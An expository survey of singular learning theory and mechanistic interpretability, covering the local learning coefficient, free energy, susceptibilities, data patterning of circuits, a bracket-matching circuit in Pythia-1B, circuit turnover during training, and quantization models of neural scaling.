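The loss is like a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. In the simplest statistical models, every setting of the weights gives different predictions, and the land around the best setting forms a bowl. Neural networks have valleys with flat floors, where the weights can change while the predictions stay the same.

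Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its predictions depend only on their sum, which ought to be zero. The excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, could then be

K(u, v) = (u + v)²

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. Within a distance of 1 from the origin, the points where the excess loss K is below a small tolerance ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, about 2 long and √(2ε) wide. The strip's area is about 0.28 when ε = 0.01 and 0.028 when ε = 0.0001, so a tolerance 100 times smaller leaves a tenth of the area.

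The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is the exponent in this relationship. For very small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears, the volume of nearly optimal weights is

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In the example, λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. For the bowl u² + v², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1.

| Excess loss | LLC | Shrinkage of the area when ε falls by a factor of 100 |
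|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 100 times |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 10 times |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 1/2 | 10 times |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | about 3 times |

Each bowl-like direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, a direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. Steepness has no effect, since 100u² + 100v² also has an LLC of 1. The LLC therefore differs from the older idea that good solutions lie in broad basins. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this local version of Watanabe's coefficient, also interprets it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights if the allowed excess loss were halved.

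### Accuracy against freedom

With n training examples, each setting of the weights contributes exp(−nL(w)) to the posterior. Settings whose excess loss is well below 1/n contribute almost as much as the best one, and those far above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The total for a region is therefore roughly

exp(−nL) × V(1/n) ∝ exp(−nL) × n^(−λ)

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

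F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. As the amount of data increases, the first term grows faster than the second, so the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. With little data, a less accurate solution can be more probable because it leaves the weights more freedom.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's, but an LLC that is lower by 5. Their free energies are equal when

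0.01n = 5 log n

which gives n ≈ 4,170. With 3,500 examples the simpler solution is about 330 times as probable as the more accurate one. With 5,000 examples the more accurate one is about 1,700 times as probable. This is the same kind of switch as the copying head's first-order transition. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one for the prior, and is reliable only when n is large.

### Pentagons and hexagons

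Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The model compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* analyses a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, where only one input is nonzero at a time. W has a column of two numbers for each input, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. The 12 numbers in W and the six in b make up the model's 18 weights.

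The researchers proved that the gradient vanishes when the tips of the arrows form certain regular polygons. In the hexagon every input has an arrow, while in the pentagon the network ignores one input. The LLC, λ, of each is half the number of directions that affect the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 of the 18 directions count, and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon the three weights of the ignored input can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

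| Arrangement | Inputs represented | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here a microscopic change corresponds exactly to a macroscopic one. Representing one more feature fixes three more weights, which raises the LLC by 1.5 and lowers the loss by about 0.021. With these values, the two main terms of the free energy predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. The hexagon also needs larger weights, which the prior makes less probable, and accounting for this raises the prediction to 601. In samples from the posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. The theory therefore predicted the switch well, but only when it included the effect of the prior, which the short formula omits.

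They also trained the model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided figure to make changes easier to see. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values matching those of the known arrangements, and then dropped. At each drop, the arrangement of the arrows changed and the estimated LLC jumped. In one typical run, the final change was from a square to a pentagon.

No training run moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though this is the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the free energies make the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon. The researchers suggest that a transition like this may not occur in training if the two regions are far apart or the loss between them is high. Gradient descent has to move between the regions in small steps, while the posterior assigns probability to both regardless of the route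 between them.

The researchers conjecture the reverse, that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. Their free-energy calculations support this for most of the transitions they observed. Two cases were inconclusive because the predicted switch came at such small sample sizes that minor errors in the LLC could remove it.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights w*, sample many settings nearby, and measure how much higher the loss is on average:

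estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The constant β is usually 1/log n. The sampler takes gradient steps with added noise, and a pull towards w* keeps it nearby. Where the loss is bowl-shaped, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep it is, because the samples spread less along steep directions. Each such direction therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, which is the correct amount.

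Mathematicians have worked out the true values for networks without nonlinear functions, and the method estimated them accurately in networks with up to 100 million weights. For most networks the true value is unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from similar models. In an image classifier, for example, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy.

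The estimates depend on the sampler's settings. In the toy model, some estimates were negative for arrangements with a lot of freedom, which is impossible for a true LLC, but they still ranked the arrangements correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the proofs that common samplers converge rely on assumptions that probably fail in landscapes with flat directions. In their tests, a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight captured the local shape best. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same kind of sampler for larger transformers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of local volume, objects that LLC estimators need many passes through the data to settle and that the pull towards w* is ad hoc. A change in the estimated LLC between two checkpoints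 is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values, provided the sampler's settings suit both checkpoints.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They smoothed the LLC curve and marked each point where it briefly levelled off as a boundary between two stages. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

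| Training steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | None reported |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens | Starts to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | None reported | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning improves | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | None found | None found |

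The LLC curve therefore located the formation of the induction circuit without requiring a definition of an induction head, an advantage over the progress measures for modular addition. However, the curve shows only that something changed. To find out what, Hoogland and colleagues had to measure attention patterns and compare the model's predictions with the frequencies of short phrases. They chose these measurements knowing the earlier work on induction heads, and a researcher who tries enough measurements will probably find one that changes in any given stage. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages, which makes the boundaries between stages less likely to be accidents.

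The induction circuit began to develop before the stages in which its heads became recognisable. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form it began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream.

In the third stage, the LLC fell while previous-token heads were developing, which conflicts with the simple expectation that a new circuit raises the LLC. The pentagon-to-hexagon type of transition does not cover this case either. If a solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the two main terms of the free energy favour it at every sample size, so there is no number of examples at which the posterior switches to it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, and describe a full theory of such stages as an open problem.

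A second model suggests that the LLC can fall because a network stops using some of its weights, even as it continues to learn. The model was a transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained to continue a numerical pattern from examples in its prompt. It first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them. Later, over two long stages, its LLC dropped sharply while many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the activations, went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other weights, which probably explains part of the drop. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

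Hoogland and colleagues also tested simpler measures based on the curvature of the loss. In the second model, these did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. But the whole study is correlational, as they acknowledge. They did not change the LLC to see whether the circuits would change too.

### From one number to a response for each head

A single LLC for the whole network can't identify which heads are involved. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a more detailed measure, the susceptibility. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. In a neural network, a small change in the training data takes the place of the field.

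Suppose a researcher gives slightly more weight, h, to one token in one context. The loss changes from L to L + h(ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token. Weights near the trained solution that predict the token well become more probable in the posterior, and those that predict it badly become less probable. Let φ be the excess loss when only the weights of a single attention head vary. The head's susceptibility to the token is

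χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the posterior near the trained weights, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Because of the second expression, researchers can estimate χ from samples of the original posterior, without retraining the model on changed data. Averages like ⟨φ⟩ also appear in the LLC estimate, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a head's own LLC changes with the data.

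Baker and colleagues compare each value with the head's average. When a value is below the average, changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, as one would expect if the head helps to predict the token. A value above the average suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

They computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-weight model on thousands of tokens, then looked for the combinations of heads whose values varied most. The leading combination responded to where words begin and end, and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next one separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four independently trained models, but accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Earlier ablations had identified the circuit's heads,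 so the method recovered a known circuit. Without the ablations, a researcher would have had less reason to single out such a small part of the variation.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, where less was known in advance. They grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that begin sentences, exponents in formulas, and opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. About half matched features found in the larger Pythia-70M by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into features. This overlap with another method's results suggests that the clusters are more than a by-product of the sampling. The clusters are not circuits, however, because they don't describe how the heads compute their predictions.

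### Changing the data to change the circuit

If susceptibilities describe how a network's structure responds to data, researchers should be able to run the calculation backwards and find data that produce a structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this. They collect the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each component and a column for each example, and write

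change in structure = χ × change in data

To get a desired change in structure, they multiply it by the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data.

They first tried to control the formation of induction heads. They found the tokens that the second combination of heads responded to most strongly, then trained new models of the same kind with those tokens weighted by 0, 1 (the usual weight), 2 or 4 in the loss, using four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

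This is an intervention, unlike the comparison of stages with the LLC curve. But anyone who knows what the heads do can choose the tokens directly, as Şahin and colleagues did. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model, so the method would be most valuable for structures whose function nobody knows yet. Removing the induction tokens also altered the heads' responses to word endings and numbers, so the change was not perfectly targeted.

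In the second, more demanding experiment, transformers had to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was properly nested, as (()) is. The training data left out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule a model learned, because the nesting rule correctly rejects them all, while the counting rule accepts them all.

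Both rules reach a training loss of zero, so under the free-energy formula, which one is preferred depends only on their LLCs. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule, and looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. Sequences that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))), should raise the LLC of the nesting solution more. Certain sequences in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two should do the same for the counting solution. They made one dataset with many more examples of the first kind and another with many more of the second, and trained 100 models on each.

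| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – | – |
| More almost-nested sequences | 0.004 | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting |
| More almost-equal sequences | 0.497 | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting |

The almost-nested sequences drove all 100 models to the counting rule, as Wang and Murfet predicted. The almost-equal sequences moved the models towards nesting, as intended, but the LLC of the counting solution fell when it should have risen. The LLC of the nesting solution fell further, so the change in the difference between them still favoured nesting. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes very small ones.

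The added examples did not reveal the intended rule, because both rules reject all of them. Adding near misses can't by itself explain the results either, since the two datasets moved the models in opposite directions. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify data that influence which algorithm a network learns. The evidence that the data have this influence through the LLC is weaker, because one of the two predictions about the LLC failed. The new examples may also have changed how quickly gradient descent learns each rule, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

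### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Wang and Murfet acknowledge that applying the free-energy argument to training assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours. They describe this assumption as a hypothesis with some support.

Their bracket task shows why the assumption can't be exactly right in general. The original dataset had 200,000 examples, so when two solutions have equal loss, an LLC gap of just 1 makes the simpler one about 200,000 times as probable under the posterior, ignoring smaller terms. With such a gap, nearly every model should have learned the same rule, but some learned one rule and some learned the other when trained on the original data. Either the two LLCs are almost equal, or chance events in training had much more influence than they would under the posterior. In the second case, the method could still work as long as raising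 a solution's LLC makes gradient descent less likely to reach it.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive a partial connection. They treat the weights late in training as particles diffusing through a porous material, where narrow passages slow their movement. Experiments with several kinds of network matched this picture, in that the weights drifted more slowly than ordinary random motion would carry them. If batches are large and the LLC is roughly constant across a region, then the weights there settle into the distribution

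p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

where γ sets the strength of the gradient and D is the rate of diffusion, which depends on the LLC. This has the same form as the posterior, with γ/D in place of the number of examples. In their account, gradient descent samples from a version of the posterior that has been adjusted for how easily training can reach each setting of the weights.

That supports using the posterior to study the neighbourhood of a trained network, as LLC estimates and susceptibilities do. It gives less support to predictions about which of several distant solutions training will find, because the distribution applies within a single region, and the pentagon and the hexagon, or the counting and nesting rules, may lie in separate ones. The distribution also describes where the weights settle after a long time, so it doesn't show how many training steps correspond to a critical number of examples,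 such as the 4,170 calculated earlier.

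## Do loss geometry and circuits agree in a billion-parameter model?

Researchers used the LLC and susceptibilities to pick out the induction circuit in small models, where earlier work had already shown what to look for. LLCs have since been estimated in much larger language models, but without a known circuit to compare them with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made that comparison in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. They identified the circuit first, using interventions alone. Choosing its components by the shape of the loss would have made any agreement between the circuit and the loss geometry circular.

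### A circuit for matching brackets

The researchers chose bracket matching because its algorithm is known. A program can solve it with a stack, a list that gains an item at every opening bracket and loses the latest one at every closing bracket. After ( [ ] { the stack holds ( and {, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be }. They therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity, such as the number of open brackets, at every position.

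Pythia-1B is mediocre at this task. With four bracket types, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages.

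| Stage | Components (layers numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads |
| Read which type of bracket is open | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13–15 |

The second stage stores the contents of the stack in a 24-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. When Ji and colleagues removed that subspace from the outputs of the stage's eight components, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like a stack. Oddly, the last three MLPs work against the correct answer on average. The researchers therefore measured a component's importance by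 how much removing it changed the predictions, whether the change improved or worsened them.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information measures how steeply a model's predictions change when its weights move. For a small change u to the weights of one component,

K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new predictions are from the old ones, and F is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a weight w sets the log-odds between two possible tokens to 2w. The Fisher information is then 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. At p = 0.5 it equals 1, so moving w by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.005. At p = 0.99 the same move produces a divergence about 25 times smaller.

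A component of Pythia-1B has millions of weights, so Ji and colleagues summarised its matrix by the trace, the total steepness over all directions. The usual LLC estimate is closely related. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a direction with steepness μ contributes

½ · tμ / (1 + tμ)

where t sets how small a rise in the loss the estimate can detect. When t is small, the contributions add up to a multiple of the Fisher trace. When t is large, every steep direction contributes about ½, as it does to a true LLC. Two directions with steepness 1 and 100 then count equally, although the second supplies 99% of the trace.

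In Pythia-1B this count never levelled off. At the upper end of the range, each tenfold increase in t made it at least four times larger, because it included ever flatter directions. The estimate therefore didn't give a single LLC for each component. Terms beyond the Fisher information typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate, so singular learning theory added almost nothing to ordinary curvature close to the trained weights.

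There is good reason to expect the Fisher trace to agree somewhat with ablation. A component affects later layers only through its output, so changing its weights has exactly the same effect on predictions as inserting the changed output into the original network. Ablation also changes the output, by setting it to zero. Both changes matter more when later layers respond strongly to that output. But the two measures may not match, because ablation is one large change in one direction, while the Fisher trace averages over small changes in every direction.

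### A trend shared by the whole model

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and the ablations ranked the 144 components in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads.

Ji and colleagues then followed every component through all 154 public checkpoints. They compared changes in its Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the effect of ablating it, after allowing for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. A smaller set of components gave nearly the same results on new strings.

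However, the correlation was almost as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56). Replacing a component's own ablation effects with the median for the whole model barely changed the correlation.

| Measure of a component | Correlation with changes in its own ablation effect | Correlation with changes in the model's median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of steep directions (large t) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
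| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace therefore mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. Ji and colleagues helped explain why by building hybrid models, with some weights from one checkpoint and some from another, to see which weights changed a component's trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, later parts of the network for 44%, and earlier parts for 35%. So a rising trace doesn't show that the component itself is learning anything.

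The other two measures are more specific to a component. The sensitivity to scaling, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, is how sharply the predictions change when the component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. It matches ablation almost perfectly, but scaling the output slightly is close to a gentle ablation, so the match is little evidence about the geometry of the weights. When the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, the correlation between the Fisher trace and ablation fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

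The count of steep directions is closest to what the LLC is supposed to measure. It tracked changes in ablation effects fairly well for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the trace but not the count. This weakens the case for finding new circuits by looking for components whose LLC rises, since the count worked worst on the one circuit they could check.

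### Components that work together

Measuring components one at a time can also miss a group whose members back each other up. Take an output

f = a + b − ab

with a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. The eight heads of layer 0 behaved much like this in the middle of training. At step 32,000, the model scored the correct closing bracket 3.55 points above a wrong one. Ablating all eight heads together cut that gap by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them separately added up to just 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33.

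The sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Ji and colleagues had predicted this from the theory. A survey of single components, by geometry or ablation, would therefore have overlooked these heads when the model depended on them most.

They also tested whether loss geometry could reveal interactions between pairs of components. For 43 pairs in the circuit, they measured how much a small change in one component's output altered the effect of a small change in the other's. They compared this with how much the effect of ablating both components differed from the effects of ablating each separately. The median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The difference is consistent but small, and 28 of the 43 pairs come from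 the same eight heads.

### Natural text and samplers that stray

At the final checkpoint, the correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. The model does seem to use part of the same circuit on natural text, since removing the stack subspace lowered its accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%.

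These correlations also depend on how the random changes to the weights are scaled. In the main analysis, the changes were proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead gave every weight changes of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Unlike these estimates, a true LLC would not depend on the scaling, and no theory yet determines which version of the estimate should match ablation.

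The most serious warning for other studies is that the usual LLC sampler moved too far from the trained weights in Pythia-1B. At standard settings, it typically moved weights by three to seven times their normal size. None of the 48 runs at either step size ended in the region where the model still made roughly the same predictions, and most of the estimates were negative. A looser setting raised the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, nearly as bad as guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. Keeping the sampler close enough required a pull towards the trained weights about 7,000 times stronger than usual, and the loss then had no real influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing small random changes directly and discarding any that altered the predictions too much.

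This test was not repeated on the smaller models in earlier LLC studies, so it doesn't overturn those results. Even the samples that strayed contained some information, since estimates based on them correlated with how well a simple linear readout could recover the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did. But these estimates did not track changes in the readout's performance from one checkpoint to the next (0.02).

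The study covers one model and one artificial task, and the researchers did not intervene in training. It shows that geometry and ablation are related, but not that geometry can locate an unknown circuit.

### Stable abilities, changing heads

The components of the bracket circuit also changed during training. In a version of the task with two types of bracket, of three heads in layer 7, one contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000, and the third at the end. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the model's preference for the correct bracket fell from 24 to 13.

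Other studies have found similar turnover. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of these copying heads started copying the name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

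To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head, compared with everything else that could have supplied the same information. The expected heads' share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it didn't shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. This is evidence that the algorithm stayed stable, but a share just above 50% leaves room for other mechanisms. They worked out the algorithm from the finished model and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints, so they could have missed a different method that operated alongside it. The tasks were simple, and all the models came from one family.

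Xu found turnover among induction heads but did not see the same turnover among heads that attend to the first token of the text.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at one ability, making a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Pythia-1B got 99% of such cases right by training step 2,000 of 143,000, and 95% at the end. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the information about number from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the same neurons remained involved, but they now sent their signal through that head. None of ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

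The circuits also generally became smaller during the first half of training. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues traced most of the agreement signal through 18 neurons and the layer-13 head, where it passed along a single direction. Ji and colleagues had picked this head at random as one of their controls from outside the bracket circuit, so a component outside one circuit can be central to another.

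### Following features instead of heads

If the heads keep changing, researchers can try to follow the features they carry. A separate sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint would produce separate lists of features, with no guarantee that they match. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints together:

f = ReLU( the sum over checkpoints c of E(c)·x(c) + b )

reconstruction of x(c) = D(c)·f + b(c)

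Here x(c) is the model's activation at checkpoint c, and f lists how active each feature is. Each checkpoint has its own matrices E(c) and D(c), so a feature can be strong at one checkpoint and absent at another.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided by the total over the checkpoints. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

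| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion tokens | Share at 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words tended to give way to features for grammatical categories. Accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens, which corresponds to Yao and colleagues' step 2,000, but the features kept changing long afterwards. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages gradually merged into shared ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders and reports that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones appear later.

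Crosscoders give less direct evidence than ablating heads does. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and used gradients to approximate the effect of removing them. They also examined only one layer, so a feature that seems to disappear may have moved to another layer.

Whether the algorithm stays the same therefore depends on how finely researchers describe it. For most of training, Pythia-1B identifies the subject's grammatical number and carries it to the verb, but the features that detect the number and the head that carries it both change. A measurement of one head, whether from ablation or from the geometry of its weights, can rise or fall sharply while the model's accuracy and the broad algorithm stay the same.

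## How can abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss curve?

Induction heads and the modular addition circuit both brought abrupt improvements, yet a large language model's loss falls smoothly for nearly all of training, and also falls smoothly as models get larger. Averaging may hide the jumps. If a model learns thousands of skills at different times, each affecting a small share of predictions, the average loss will fall smoothly. Induction heads would then stand out only because they help with so many tokens at once. But small enough steps can add up to any smooth curve, so we can't infer the steps from the curve alone.

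### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. They call a skill or piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks a quantum (plural quanta), after the discrete packets of energy in physics. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The loss depends only on which quanta a model has learned.
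- Models learn the most useful quanta first, and scaling up takes them further down the same list.
- The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^−(1+α)

Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A model with the first K quanta still does badly wherever it needs one of the others. Its excess loss over a model with every quantum is therefore proportional to

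the sum over k > K of k^−(1+α) ≈ K^−α / α

With α = 0.5, a model with 100 quanta lacks the skill it needs for 7.6% of predictions, and a model with 400 lacks it for 3.8%, so quadrupling the number of quanta halves the excess loss. The next skill after the first 100 affects only about 0.04% of predictions, so learning it suddenly would not noticeably change the average loss.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, K grows in proportion to the network's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. The dataset can also limit K, because a network needs some minimum number of examples that use a quantum to learn it. Rarer quanta need a larger dataset to reach that minimum, so K grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the number of examples, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times the weights or eight times the data. Training steps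 follow the same law as data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often predictions need it.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and the frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The average loss fell with network size, data and training steps roughly as the theory predicts, so the mechanism works on data with this structure.

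### Is language made of quanta?

To test whether language has that structure, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. A token that depends on a single quantum should become easy to predict at one particular model size. Some tokens did, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that several quanta contribute to each of these predictions, much as many genes contribute to a person's height. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small quanta can reproduce any gradual curve. Each model size also had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

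They then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same weights to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, compared with the −1.083 implied by the Pythia scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.083.

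Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but many other values would be too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a size exponent of 0.35 for the Chinchilla language models, from a fit that allows for a loss floor. That exponent implies −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measurement.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also treat quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others.

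### Demand and difficulty

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) allows for skills that build on others. Its quanta are reusable computations that a network acquires suddenly and that any given input either needs or doesn't. The order in which the network learns them depends on each quantum's demand, p, which is the share of examples that need it, and its conditional complexity, κ, which is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do.

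Both come from the rule for gradient descent. Each update averages the gradients of all examples, but only a share p of them pull the weights towards a particular missing quantum. If those examples pull with average strength s, the learning rate is η, and the weights have a distance d to travel, then

steps needed ≈ d / (η p s) ∝ κ / p, where κ = d/s

The network should next acquire whichever available quantum has the highest priority, p/κ. Suppose 4% of examples need one skill, with κ = 8, and 1% need another, with κ = 1. Their priorities are 0.005 and 0.01, so the network learns the rarer skill first. If the rarer skill is a building block for the common one, and learning it lowers the common skill's κ to 2, the common skill's priority rises to 0.02. Minniti and colleagues give the example of learning to compute x⁸, which may be much easier for a network that can already square numbers.

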